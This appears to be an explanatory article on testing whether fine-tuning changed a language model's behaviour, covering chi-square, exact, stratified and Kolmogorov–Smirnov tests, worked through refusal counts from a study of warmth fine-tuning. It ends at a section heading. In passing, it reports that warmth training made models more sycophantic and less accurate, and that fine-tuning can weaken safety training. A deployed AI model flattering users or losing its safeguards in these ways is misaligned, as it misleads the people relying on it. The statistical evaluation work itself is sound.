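# Can a chi-square test show that fine-tuning left a model's behaviour unchanged?

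## What a regression check on a fine-tuned model is asked to show

A regression check compares a changed piece of software with the version it replaces to find unintended changes. Teams that build products on large language models run these checks after fine-tuning. A common method is to sort a batch of answers from each model, old and new, into categories, count them, and run a statistical test on the two sets of counts. If the test shows no significant difference, the team often records that the model's behaviour has not changed.

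Fine-tuning is a second, smaller round of training. A model first learns from an enormous body of text, and what it learns is stored in its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers then adjust those weights by training the model on a much narrower set of examples, often prompts paired with the answers they want. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of further training on a large collection of radiological images. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) reports that CoCounsel, an AI assistant for lawyers, was fine-tuned on about 30,000 legal questions, which a team of lawyers, domain experts and engineers refined over six months.

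Training a model to give better answers about contracts can also change its answers about medication, because the same weights produce both. *Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025), a guide to safety testing from Singapore's government technology agency, cites earlier research in which fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data weakened a model's safety training. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports smaller unexpected changes across versions of Anthropic's Claude models. One version wrote JavaScript when the task called for Python, and another wrapped its output in unrequested metadata. Those checks were few and manual, but an overall accuracy score would not have revealed the failures.

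Developers often continue fine-tuning a model after release to keep it up to date, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, so teams re-test repeatedly. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes rerunning a frozen set of prompts whenever the model changes, to catch new factual errors or weakened refusals. The new model is free to word its answers differently.

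A regression check can't reasonably require identical wording, because language models usually choose their words partly at random and can answer the same prompt differently each time. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluations, reports that two runs of a single model can produce scores further apart than those published for two rival models. Some difference between the old and new counts is therefore expected even if fine-tuning changed nothing, and the team has to decide whether the difference it sees is larger than chance would produce.

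### From free text to counts

A team must sort outputs into categories, called bins, before it can count them. In a multiple-choice test, the answer options are the bins. Free text needs a sorting rule, and Goh and colleagues describe three kinds for detecting refusals. A keyword rule searches each answer for stock phrases such as "I cannot". A classifier is a model trained on labelled examples specifically to detect refusals. The third method asks a general-purpose language model to judge whether the answer amounts to a refusal. This method costs more to run but handles unusual wording better, and it worked best in the agency's own trial on two chatbots.

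All of these labelling methods make mistakes. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared two of them with human readers on answers to 450 prompts. When the readers agreed, phrase matching gave the same label 90.0% of the time, and the WildGuard classifier did so 96.3% of the time. In *FalseReject* (2025), an automatic judge sorted 500 outputs into direct refusal, safe partial compliance and full compliance, and matched the majority of nine human readers on 92.5% of them.

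At a labelling error rate of 4%, eight answers in a batch of 200 are mislabelled, which can account for the entire difference a team is trying to judge. Worse, fine-tuning can change the error rate. If the new model turns people down more gently, without the stock phrases, a keyword rule will count fewer refusals even though the model refuses as often as before.

### P-values, errors and power

Suppose a team fine-tunes a customer-service model. The team draws 200 prompts at random from its logs to give the old model and another 200 to give the new one, and a judge model sorts the answers into four categories. The numbers are invented.

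| Response | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Complies fully | 130 | 122 |
| Complies partly | 30 | 32 |
| Refuses | 30 | 38 |
| Other (empty, garbled, off the subject) | 10 | 8 |
| Total | 200 | 200 |

Refusals rose from 15% to 19%. A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, a claim to be tested against the data. For a table like this, the usual null hypothesis is homogeneity, meaning that both models have the same probability for every bin. The test then produces a p-value. Wasserstein and Lazar (2016), writing for the American Statistical Association in *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*, define it informally as the probability, under a specified statistical model, of data at least as extreme as the data observed.

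The chi-square test combines the differences between the two columns into a single number, and here it gives p = 0.69. If fine-tuning had changed none of the four probabilities, two batches of 200 would still differ by at least this much about 69 times in 100. Because the calculation assumes that nothing changed, it cannot measure how likely that assumption is. The result therefore does not mean there is a 69% probability that nothing changed, although people often read it that way.

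By convention, a team rejects the null hypothesis when p falls below 0.05. In a Type I error, the team rejects a null hypothesis that is true, and investigates or holds back a model that did not change. In a Type II error, it fails to reject a null hypothesis that is false, and a real change goes out to users. The 0.05 threshold limits the Type I error rate to about 5% but does not limit the Type II error rate.

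Power is the probability that a test rejects its null hypothesis when a stated alternative is true, so it depends on the alternative. For the refusal row alone, if fine-tuning had raised the refusal rate from 15% to 30%, a comparison of 200 answers with 200 would detect the change about 95% of the time. If the rate had risen from 15% to 20%, the same comparison would miss the change about 74% of the time, and the team would report a clean result even though the model turned away one more user in every twenty.

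### Absence of evidence

The same problem arises in medicine. In *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, Altman and Bland (1995) objected to the habit of calling a clinical trial "negative" when it finds no significant difference between treatments. The word implies that the trial has shown there is no difference, when usually it has only failed to show that there is one.

One trial compared two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins, the drug octreotide and an injection procedure called sclerotherapy. The investigators reportedly calculated that they needed 1,800 patients, but they enrolled 100. With so few, the trial had a 5% chance of a significant result if the difference they considered worthwhile existed. A test at the 0.05 level comes out significant about 5% of the time when the treatments are identical, so this trial could hardly distinguish a worthwhile difference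 from no difference. The investigators concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their 95% confidence interval, the range of differences reasonably compatible with the data, extended to a difference of 20 percentage points between the cure rates.

The invented table has a milder form of the same defect. The 95% confidence interval for the change in the refusal rate runs from a fall of about 3 percentage points to a rise of about 11. It is correct to report that the data show no significant difference, but concluding from them that the rate did not change would be a guess.

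Researchers often treat a non-significant result as showing no effect. *Reporting and interpreting non-significant results in animal cognition research* examined 278 claims about non-significant results in paper abstracts and classed 63% of them as claims of no effect. Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, reminds biologists that conventional p-value analysis can provide evidence against a null hypothesis but not for it. The old term "accepting" a hypothesis is partly to blame for the mistake. *Statistical significance and its critics* points out that Jerzy Neyman, one of the founders of hypothesis testing, used it only as shorthand for not rejecting the hypothesis. The same article argues against abandoning significance tests, but objects to automatically inferring "no difference" from a non-significant result, because that rule would miss real differences far too often.

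A check on five answers from each model can miss even large changes in behaviour. With counts this small, statisticians use Fisher's exact test instead of chi-square. For five answers per model, it rejects at the 0.05 level only if the two models' refusal counts differ by at least four. If the true refusal rate doubles from 15% to 30%, the test will find no significant difference in about 98.5% of attempts, compared with 99.8% if the rate stays at 15%. It would miss even a jump from 20% to 60% about six times in seven, and it has a good chance of detecting only a near-total reversal of behaviour.

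Putting the same five prompts to both models does not help. The natural exact test then compares the number of prompts that changed from compliance to refusal with the number that changed the other way. Even if all five change in the same direction, the two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625, so no result would let the team reject the null hypothesis at 0.05.

*The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026) lists published audits of the brands that language models recommend which ran each prompt five times. In its simulations of such audits, five runs gave power of 0.15 to 0.19 against a large effect, and power reached 0.8 only at 15 to 25 runs. These results call for some caution because Żatuchin is affiliated with a company that sells a product built on the protocol, and had to withdraw several results from an earlier version of the paper. But the refusal arithmetic above does not depend on those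 simulations, and its results are at least as unfavourable to small samples.

### Three null hypotheses

More data would fix the low power, but the null hypothesis would still be that the two models are identical, whereas most teams want to know whether the new one has changed enough to matter. To answer that, a team needs a margin, the smallest difference that would matter, fixed before anyone sees the data. The customer-service team might choose 5 percentage points in the refusal rate because it could accept one more refusal in fifty conversations but not one more in twenty. The team has to choose this number itself, because statistics can't determine it. If it waits until it has seen a 4-point rise, it could easily persuade itself that 5 points is acceptable.

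*Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (Liu and Gandy, 2026) describes three ways to frame the test. D is the true size of the difference between the models, and θ is the margin, the largest difference a team will tolerate.

| Null hypothesis | Rejecting it permits the claim that | Not rejecting it permits the claim that |
|---|---|---|
| Equality null: D = 0 | the models differ, perhaps trivially | the data did not reveal a difference |
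| Tolerance null: D ≤ θ | the change exceeds the tolerance | the data did not reveal an excessive change |
| Equivalence null: D ≥ θ | the difference is smaller than the margin | the data did not rule out a difference that matters |

The tolerance null (Liu and Gandy call this "robust" testing) is the easiest to misuse. Because somebody chose its threshold with care, a non-significant result feels like a finding that the change is tolerable, but it means only that the test failed to show that the change exceeds the threshold. A tolerance null does spare a team from alarms over trivial differences, which a test of equality will raise if the sample is large enough.

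The equivalence null reverses the burden of proof by assuming that fine-tuning changed the model by at least the margin. The team must then use data to reject that assumption, usually with a pair of one-sided tests (TOST), one for each direction of change. A team that wants a clean result does best to collect very little data under the equality and tolerance nulls, but under the equivalence null a model tested on very little data will almost certainly fail.

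The refusal row of the table, with 5 points as both tolerance and margin, shows how weak the evidence from a non-rejection can be. The observed rise of 4 points is too small to reject equality, and it is within the tolerance, so the tolerance null is not rejected either. Nor is the equivalence null, because the data are also compatible with a rise of 10 or 11 points. The same counts therefore reject none of the three hypotheses, even though the third, unlike the first two, rules out identical models. A team that picked the equality test could write "no change detected" in its release notes, while one that picked the equivalence test would have to write that it could not rule out a change big enough to matter.

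### What it means to certify a model

Certifying a fine-tuned model means claiming that a stated difference is smaller than a stated margin, on stated prompts, with a controlled chance of being wrong. The phrase "behaviour unchanged" leaves out the difference, the margin, the prompts and the chance of error. For the customer-service model, the claim might be that the refusal rate changed by less than 5 percentage points on prompts like those in the company's logs, based on a check that a model whose rate had changed by 5 points or more would pass at most 5% of the time.

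*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) also uses "certification" to mean equivalence within a stated margin, and adds that collecting enough responses is not sufficient, because the test still has to be run and passed. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) instead uses it to mean putting an upper bound on one model's rate of harmful answers, which doesn't involve comparing two models. A new model could stay under such a bound and still refuse, or comply, far more often than the one it replaced.

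The prompts limit the claim as much as the margin does. A passing check on prompts from a help desk's logs covers only the kinds of requests that its customers make. If the company later uses the same model for a medical helpline, the check doesn't show that the model's behaviour there is unchanged, because the refusals that matter may be responses to requests that never appear in the logs.

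## Refusal counts in models fine-tuned for warmth

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, tested whether fine-tuning a chatbot for a friendlier tone changes anything else. *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026, titled *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. The preprint lists how often each model refused to answer before and after fine-tuning. These figures can be used to run a chi-square test on real counts and see how much the result depends on which counts are included.

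The researchers took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT, containing 3,667 replies. They had GPT-4o rewrite every reply in the voice of a close, supportive friend, with instructions to keep the facts unchanged. They then fine-tuned five models (Llama-8B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o) on the rewritten replies and compared each one with its original version.

All ten models answered 500 questions from each of three datasets: TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and MedQA (medicine). They also answered 125 questions about conspiracy theories (Disinfo). Each question came in many versions. In some, the user mentioned feeling sad, and in others, the user proposed a wrong answer.

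Error rates rose on every dataset, by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on Disinfo and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The average rise was 7.4 points, and it reached 11.9 when the user expressed sadness. As a control, the researchers fine-tuned some of the models on replies rewritten in a cold style. Those models did about as well as the originals or better, so warmth is a more likely cause of the errors than fine-tuning itself.

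Standard benchmarks showed much less change. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Ibrahim and colleagues found the warm models comparable to the originals, except that Llama-8B fell by 8.6 points on MMLU. GPT-4o also fell on MMLU, from 84.3% to 82.2%, and the confidence intervals do not overlap. Whether a two-point loss still counts as "comparable" depends on the margin allowed, and the researchers did not specify one. On AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, they found that warm and original models refused at similar rates.

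### Where the refusal counts come from

The models also refused some of the ordinary questions. The researchers identified these refusals by searching the answers for phrases such as "I cannot", "as an AI" and "I do not have". This method misses gentle refusals and can also overcount. A warm reply that begins "I can't imagine how hard this has been" would count as a refusal even if it went on to answer the question, and "I do not have" also matches honest admissions of ignorance. The calculations below use the uncorrected counts.

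A test also needs the number of answers behind each count. The preprint gives 14,000 for each of the three larger datasets and 2,675 for Disinfo. These must be totals per model, because ten models with 44,675 answers each would produce 446,750 answers, close to the 439,960 the researchers analysed after removing most refusals. If each total covered a pair of models, there would be only half as many answers.

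Fourteen thousand answers to 500 questions is 28 per question. The appendix also appears to contain 28 question templates: ten that state no belief, nine in which the user proposes a wrong answer, and nine in which the user doubts the right one.

### The chi-square test, step by step

On TriviaQA, Llama-8B refused 45 times before warmth training and 61 times after. The table shows the observed counts, with expected counts in brackets.

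| Llama-8B on TriviaQA | Original | Warm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 45 (53) | 61 (53) | 106 |
| Did not refuse | 13,955 (13,947) | 13,939 (13,947) | 27,894 |
| Total | 14,000 | 14,000 | 28,000 |

The expected counts are based on homogeneity, the hypothesis that both models refuse at the same rate. Each cell's expected count is its row total times its column total, divided by the grand total. The two models gave the same number of answers and refused 106 times between them, so the expected count is 53 refusals for each model.

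Pearson's chi-square statistic measures how far the observed counts (O) lie from the expected counts (E):

X² = Σ (O − E)² / E

Every cell in this table differs from its expected count by 8, so the chi-square statistic is 64/53 + 64/53 + 64/13,947 + 64/13,947, or 2.42. Nearly all of it comes from the refusal row, where the expected counts are 53 rather than 13,947.

To convert the statistic into a p-value, we need the degrees of freedom, the number of cells that can vary once the totals are fixed. The formula is (rows − 1) × (columns − 1), which gives 1 here because once we know that 45 of the 106 refusals belong to the original model, the totals determine the other three cells. With one degree of freedom, the statistic must reach 3.84 to be significant at the 0.05 level. A value of 2.42 gives p = 0.12.

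The test finds no significant change, although refusals rose by more than a third. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two refusal rates runs from about 0.92 to 1.99, so these 28,000 answers are compatible with anything from an 8% fall in refusals to almost a doubling.

When a larger table gives a significant result, residuals help identify which cells changed. The Pearson residual of a cell is (O − E)/√E, and the squared residuals add up to X². Here they are −1.10 and +1.10 in the refusal row and below 0.1 in size in the other row. Statisticians often prefer the adjusted residual, which also divides by √((1 − row share)(1 − column share)), because under homogeneity it behaves like a standard normal score, so values beyond about 2 in either direction are worth examining. In a two-by-two table every adjusted residual has the same size, here 1.56, which is the square root of the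 X² value of 2.42.

Residuals are more useful with several response categories. The invented customer-service table has four, which gives three degrees of freedom, and its chi-square statistic is 1.48. The refusal row contributes 0.94 of that. But the threshold for three degrees of freedom is 7.81, so a change confined to refusals has to be considerably larger to be significant than it would in a test of refusals alone.

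### When expected counts are small

The chi-square distribution is a smooth curve that only approximates the behaviour of whole-number counts. A common rule is to trust the approximation for a two-by-two table when every expected count is at least 5. For larger tables, the usual advice is that expected counts should be at least 5 in four-fifths of the cells and not close to zero in any.

The rule applies to expected counts, not observed ones. Qwen-32B refused once on Disinfo before the warmth training and 23 times after. The expected count is 12, so the approximation is acceptable despite the observed count of 1. GPT-4o's refusals on the same dataset rose from 3 to 5, so the expected count is only 4 and an exact test is safer.

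Both versions of GPT-4o gave the same number of answers, so if the training had changed nothing, the eight refusals would have been split between them almost like eight coin tosses. A split at least as uneven as 3 to 5 would then occur about 73% of the time, so Fisher's exact test gives p ≈ 0.73. The chi-square approximation gives a much lower p-value, 0.48, but the conclusion would be the same.

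Rare refusals also limit what any such test can detect. If two large batches of equal size contain five refusals in total, all in the same batch, the difference falls just short of significance, as with the five prompts that all changed in one direction. Collecting more answers helps only if it produces more refusals.

A permutation test can be used when no ready-made exact test exists. The analyst shuffles the labels "original" and "warm" among the answers thousands of times, recomputes the statistic each time, and counts how often it is at least as extreme as the real one. Shuffling individual answers still assumes that the answers are independent, which is doubtful here.

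### One dataset, four datasets, or the total

With fine-tuning, Llama-8B's refusals went from 65 to 66 on Disinfo and from 708 to 56 on MedQA. A team that tested it only on Disinfo would have found almost no change. The next table gives the full counts for Llama-8B and Qwen-32B, with a chi-square statistic for each comparison.

| Dataset | Answers per model | Llama-8B refusals | X² | Qwen-32B refusals | X² |
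|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinfo | 2,675 | 65 → 66 | 0.01 | 1 → 23 | 20.3 |
| MedQA | 14,000 | 708 → 56 | 572.0 | 32 → 64 | 10.7 |
| TriviaQA | 14,000 | 45 → 61 | 2.4 | 7 → 93 | 74.2 |
| TruthfulQA | 14,000 | 129 → 50 | 35.1 | 266 → 124 | 52.4 |
| All four pooled | 44,675 | 947 → 233 | 437.8 | 306 → 304 | 0.01 |

For Llama-8B, pooling the datasets gives strong evidence that refusals fell. The total did fall, but most of it comes from MedQA, so pooling hides the rise on TriviaQA.

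Qwen-32B is the more worrying case because its pooled refusal counts are almost identical (306 and 304, p = 0.94), yet its refusals changed significantly on all four datasets. After warmth training, the model refused thirteen times as often on TriviaQA and less than half as often on TruthfulQA, and the increases and decreases across the datasets happened to nearly cancel.

Pooling can also make an unchanged model look as if it has changed. Suppose Llama-8B had not changed, and still refused 5.1% of MedQA questions and 0.3% of TriviaQA questions. A team tests the old version on 1,000 medical and 3,000 trivia questions, and the new version on 3,000 medical and 1,000 trivia questions. It should expect about 61 refusals from the old version and 155 from the new one. The pooled statistic would be about 42, which is very strong evidence of a difference, but the difference would be due entirely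 to the mix of questions.

The Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test deals with this by comparing the models only within each dataset, or stratum. For each stratum, it subtracts the number of refusals expected under homogeneity from the old model's count. It then adds these differences across strata, squares the sum, and divides by the sum of the differences' variances. In the example with the shifted mix, the statistic correctly drops from 42 to about 0.01.

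Stratifying by dataset gains little when both models answer the same prompts, because the mix of prompts cannot shift. For Llama-8B, the stratified statistic is 441.6, against 437.8 for the pooled table. Stratifying does not help for Qwen-32B either. The original model's observed counts minus its expected counts are −11 on Disinfo, −16 on MedQA, −43 on TriviaQA and +71 on TruthfulQA. These differences sum to 1 and their variances sum to about 151, so the statistic is 1²/151, or 0.007. The stratified test detects shifts in a common direction, so opposite shifts cancel, as they do in the pooled table.

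A simple remedy is to add the four separate chi-square statistics instead of the signed differences. For Qwen-32B they total 157.6 with four degrees of freedom, above the 9.49 needed for significance. The signed adjusted residuals then show where the warm model's refusals changed: +4.5 on Disinfo, +3.3 on MedQA, +8.6 on TriviaQA and −7.2 on TruthfulQA.

Testing each dataset separately means running twenty tests, because there are five models and four datasets. If nothing had changed, an average of one test would be significant by chance. Fifteen of the twenty are significant, so chance is a poor explanation. Changes can still cancel out within a dataset. For example, Disinfo has 125 questions, and Llama-8B's 65 and 66 refusals could be on quite different ones.

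### Twenty-eight answers to one question

All of these tests assume that the answers are independent, but they are not, because the 14,000 answers in each large dataset come from only 500 questions. If a question provokes a refusal in one version, it probably does so in others. The warm Llama-8B's 61 refusals on TriviaQA could come from as few as three questions and the original's 45 from as few as two, in which case a single question might account for the whole rise.

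The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this likeness. It is 0 when answers to the same question are no more alike than answers to different questions, and 1 when all the answers to a question agree. With m answers per question, the variance of an estimated rate grows by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent answers that would be equally informative.

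The refusal totals alone aren't enough to calculate ρ, so a value has to come from other studies. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of flattery and undue agreement in Google's Gemini models, measured 0.171 across repeated uses of the same prompts. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individuals in their answers, measured 0.258. With 28 answers per question, those values give design effects of 5.6 and 8.0, so the 14,000 answers would be equivalent to about 2,500 or 1,760 independent ones.

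Neither value is extreme. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark that builds about 45 questions from each industrial maintenance rule, has an average ρ of 0.896, so 45 questions from the same rule give about as much information as one. *evalci* cites earlier work in which allowing for repeated answers more than tripled standard errors, a design effect above 9.

Rao and Scott (1984), in *On Chi-Squared Tests for Multiway Contingency Tables*, showed that when survey data are clustered, Pearson's statistic no longer follows the ordinary chi-square distribution under the null hypothesis. It behaves like a weighted sum of chi-square variables, with weights that depend on the design effects. Their correction scales the statistic down. For a two-by-two table with the same design effect in both columns, this means dividing the statistic by that design effect.

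| Llama-8B | Uncorrected X² | ρ = 0.171 | ρ = 0.258 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 572.0 | 101.8 | 71.8 | 20.4 |
| TruthfulQA | 35.1 | 6.2 | 4.4 | 1.3 |
| TriviaQA | 2.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The MedQA result remains significant even in the worst case, in which all 28 answers to a question agree. The TruthfulQA result has an uncorrected p-value of about 3 in a billion, but it stops being significant once ρ exceeds 0.30. The correction further weakens the already weak TriviaQA result.

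The correction also makes the expected-count rule harder to meet. In Rao and Scott's 1992 version, the analyst divides both the refusals and the answers by the design effect and then runs an ordinary test. At ρ = 0.171, Llama-8B's 45 and 61 refusals on TriviaQA become about 8 and 11, and the expected count falls from 53 to 9.4, which is not far above the rule's minimum.

Different corrections can lead to different conclusions, as Reed (2004) showed in *Adjusted Chi-Square Statistics* with hypothetical data on the patients of 29 doctors. Pearson's statistic was 11.77 (p = 0.0007). Five corrections for a ρ of only 0.094 reduced it to between 1.16 and 4.22, and only one of the five results remained significant. Reed cautions that such adjustments may behave badly when there are few clusters. Five hundred questions is a decent number of clusters, but the caution still applies if most of the refusals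 come from a handful of them.

Most regression checks need a caveat about the design effect. Dividing by it is right when the old and new models answer different questions, because one model may happen to draw more of the questions that provoke refusals. Ibrahim and colleagues, however, gave all their models the same questions. A provocative question then raises both counts, so much of its influence drops out of the comparison. *Who Gets Named* notes that each of its models answered every prompt, so the usual correction would go in the wrong direction for comparisons between models.

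*The Granularity Gap* gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Its 8,830 responses have a design effect of 5.15, which suggests an effective sample of about 1,716. But the models all answered the same 350 prompts, and a prompt-by-prompt comparison of three generations of Gemini gave a test statistic of 243.5, against 293.6 when every response was treated as independent. The two statistics come from different tests and aren't strictly comparable, but the 17% drop is much smaller than the fivefold drop the design effect would suggest.

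This doesn't make the plain chi-square test valid, because fine-tuning may flip all 28 versions of one question together, which would cluster the changes themselves. The sound approach is to treat each question as one observation and analyse its change in refusals. The published totals don't permit this paired analysis, but the researchers' online data should. Until someone runs it, the corrected figures above are best read as a check on how robust the MedQA and TruthfulQA results are.

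Asking new questions is a better way to get more information than repeating the same ones, because the effective number of answers per question can never exceed 1/ρ. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) illustrates this limit with models that rate the same item repeatedly. In its most correlated case, going from ten ratings to twenty raised the effective number from 1.116 to 1.123. At ρ = 0.258, the 28 answers to each question are equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and more repetition could not raise that above 3.9.

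A team should also record whether it counted questions or answers. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* cites Anthropic's Claude 2 documentation, which reports that 4 of 328 prompts drew a response worse than a fixed refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, so readers cannot calculate the rate of bad responses from the count of prompts. The warmth preprint reports the number of refused answers but not how many questions they came from.

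### "Similar refusal rates"

The researchers ran AdvBench to test a rival explanation of their main result, that fine-tuning had caused the extra errors by weakening the models' safety training in general. They had GPT-4o judge whether each answer complied with the harmful request or showed willingness to. The preprint gives a refusal rate and a 95% confidence interval for each model. The last column below is a rough calculation from those intervals that treats the two sets of answers as separate samples. A paired analysis might well give a narrower range.

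| Model | Original | Warm | Approximate 95% interval for the change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B | 99.0% | 98.7% | −1.6 to +1.0 |
| Llama-70B | 95.4% | 93.5% | −4.7 to +0.9 |
| Llama-8B | 97.9% | 98.3% | −1.2 to +2.0 |
| Mistral-Small | 51.5% | 52.1% | −5.6 to +6.8 |
| GPT-4o | 98.7% | 98.5% | −1.6 to +1.2 |

This is reasonable evidence against the rival explanation. Errors rose by 7.4 points on average, while no model's refusal rate changed by more than 2 points. The *Nature* version cautiously concludes that weakened guardrails are unlikely to explain the loss of accuracy.

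The evidence that refusals of harmful requests did not change is uneven. With a margin of 5 percentage points, four of the models would pass, but Mistral-Small would not, because its interval includes a fall of more than 5 points. A percentage-point margin is also lenient when models refuse nearly every request. Llama-70B's compliance with harmful requests rose from 4.6% to 6.5%, a relative increase of about two-fifths, although that could be chance.

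Refusal rates changed substantially on the study's other prompts. Llama-8B refused about one medical answer in 20 before the warmth training and one in 250 after it. Llama-70B went from 633 refusals to 50, whereas the version trained on cold replies refused 710 times. Part of the drop may be due to the keyword rule missing gentler refusals. Mistral-Small refused more often after warmth training on all four datasets. These results don't contradict the AdvBench finding, but the claim that refusal rates stayed similar is false for these models unless it is limited to AdvBench.

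Even for harmful requests, the finding may not carry over to other models or training recipes. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, applied the same kind of warm rewriting to four smaller models and tested them on 300 different harmful prompts. Compliance rose above the original level in two of the four. Their learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) was twenty times the one Ibrahim and colleagues used for their open models, and they scored refusals by keyword. Any of these differences might explain the discrepancy. A company that fine-tunes its own model for warmth would need to test refusals on that model, even if its training data closely resembled the data used in these studies.

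## Text features and 1-to-5 scores: the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on grouped data

A chi-square test treats bins as unordered labels, which suits refusals. Many other measurements of a model's output are ordered, such as the length of an answer or a score from 1 to 5. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares two sets of ordered values. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) used it to detect whether a provider had replaced the model behind an API. It worked well on the paper's data, which were finely graded measurements of thousands of texts. On a few hundred scores from 1 to 5, the standard version of the test misses changes it should detect.

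### Measuring 22,000 texts per model

Dima and colleagues had five older OpenAI models, from the small text-ada-001 to gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, write fictional reviews, news stories and tweets. They collected 22,000 texts from each model and used software to measure features of each text, including word count, the proportion of long words, reading ease, range of vocabulary, sentiment, and how analytical or authentic the writing seems. They also measured perplexity, which is high when an older language model, GPT-2, assigns low probabilities to the words in a text.

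The KS test works with cumulative distributions. For word count, the cumulative distribution F(x) is the share of texts with x words or fewer. If 40% of the old model's texts and 55% of the new model's have at most 100 words, the gap at 100 words is 0.15. The KS statistic, D, is the largest such gap at any value:

D = max |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|

*The power of visualizing distributional differences* (Konstantinou, Mrkvička and Myllymäki, 2024) gives a 5% cutoff for D equivalent to 1.36 × √((n₁ + n₂)/(n₁n₂)) for large samples of sizes n₁ and n₂. With 22,000 texts from each model, any D above 0.013 is significant.

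As a sanity check, Dima and colleagues split each model's texts into two halves of 11,000 and compared their perplexities. D ranged from 0.008 to 0.015, below the cutoff of 0.018 for samples of that size. When they compared different models, D ranged from 0.183 to 0.516, so the test clearly distinguished them.

They also tried a subtler change, using a Llama 3 model and 3,000 book reviews per version. They added a line to the prompt telling the model that it was the "darkest and saddest LLM ever", along with an instruction to ignore that line. The average sentiment score fell from 0.58 to 0.42, and the KS test gave a p-value of about 5 × 10⁻²⁶. Oddly, a line about being the "brightest and happiest" LLM also lowered sentiment, to 0.48. The KS test detected both changes, but D has no sign, so finding the direction of each change required comparing the averages.

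### A p-value of 1.000 for a real change

*You've Changed* describes the p-value as the probability that the null hypothesis is true, and so that two samples came from the same model. This is the misreading described earlier for the chi-square test. The p-value is calculated by assuming that the null hypothesis is true, so it cannot be the probability of that hypothesis.

In one experiment in *You've Changed*, the researchers replaced 1% of the texts from text-davinci-003 with texts from gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. They compared this mixture with the pure collection and got D = 0.003 and p = 1.000. If p were the probability of no change, as the misreading assumes, this result would make it certain that nothing had changed, even though the researchers had deliberately made the collections different.

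That p-value is also suspiciously high. Two independent samples of 22,000 texts from an unchanged model would typically have a D of about 0.008 by chance alone, and a D as small as 0.003 would occur less than once in a thousand tries. Neighbouring mixtures may have had most of their texts in common, which would remove nearly all the random variation. This would explain why the reported gaps between neighbouring mixtures are close to the difference between the two models' perplexity distributions, 0.365, multiplied by the share of texts replaced.

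Overlap between samples would affect the paper's sensitivity figures. Using word counts from 11,000 texts, the KS test distinguished 97% of pairs that differed by 3% of their texts, but none that differed by 2%. With 22,000 texts, it distinguished 84% of pairs at 2% and none at 1%. Independent samples should give false alarms about 5% of the time even when nothing has changed, so a detection rate of exactly zero is another sign of overlap. A developer who collects fresh texts every week should expect a much less clear-cut limit, with some 1% changes detected and some 3% changes missed.

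### Combining many features

Testing eleven features at the 0.05 level would give at least one false alarm about 43% of the time if the features were independent. Dima and colleagues used two methods to control this false-alarm rate.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With eleven features, the threshold becomes 0.05/11, or about 0.0045, and a team concludes that the model has changed if any feature's p-value falls below it. This keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5% or less even if the features are related, but each feature then needs a larger gap to count as significant. With 11,000 texts, the corrected tests detected every 4% difference but no 3% differences. Testing word count alone did better, but a team would not usually know in advance to pick that feature.

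Fisher's method combines the p-values themselves. For k independent tests, it calculates

Ψ = −2 Σ ln pᵢ

and compares the result with a chi-square distribution with 2k degrees of freedom. Suppose three features each give p = 0.10. None of them would pass a Bonferroni threshold of 0.0167, but Ψ is 13.8 on 6 degrees of freedom, which gives a combined p-value of 0.03. Several weak signs of change can therefore add up to a significant result.

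Combining related features can count the same evidence more than once. If the three features were near-copies of one another, together they would still justify only p = 0.10. Dima and colleagues combined word count, sentiment and a measure of vocabulary range, which they describe as "arguably independent". The combination performed about as well as Bonferroni with all the features. But longer texts can easily differ in sentiment or vocabulary too, so a team should check the independence assumption on its own data.

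### Two hundred scores from 1 to 5

In this invented example, a team uses a judge model to score 200 answers from the old model and 200 from the new one on a scale from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent). Each answer responds to a different prompt, so the answers are independent.

| Score | Old model | New model | Old, cumulative | New, cumulative | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 14 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
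| 2 | 20 | 28 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 50 | 56 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 80 | 70 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 40 | 32 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The largest gap, at a score of 3, is D = 0.09. The large-sample cutoff is 1.36 × √(400/40,000), or 0.136, and the standard p-value is 0.39. The chi-square test gives a similar result, with a statistic of 3.90 on 4 degrees of freedom and p = 0.42. A team that ran both tests might be reassured by the agreement.

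The average score fell from 3.60 to 3.39, though, and a test of the difference between the averages gives p = 0.056, just short of significance. The 95% confidence interval runs from almost no change to a fall of 0.43 points, which could well matter to the team's customers.

### Why ties make the p-value too large

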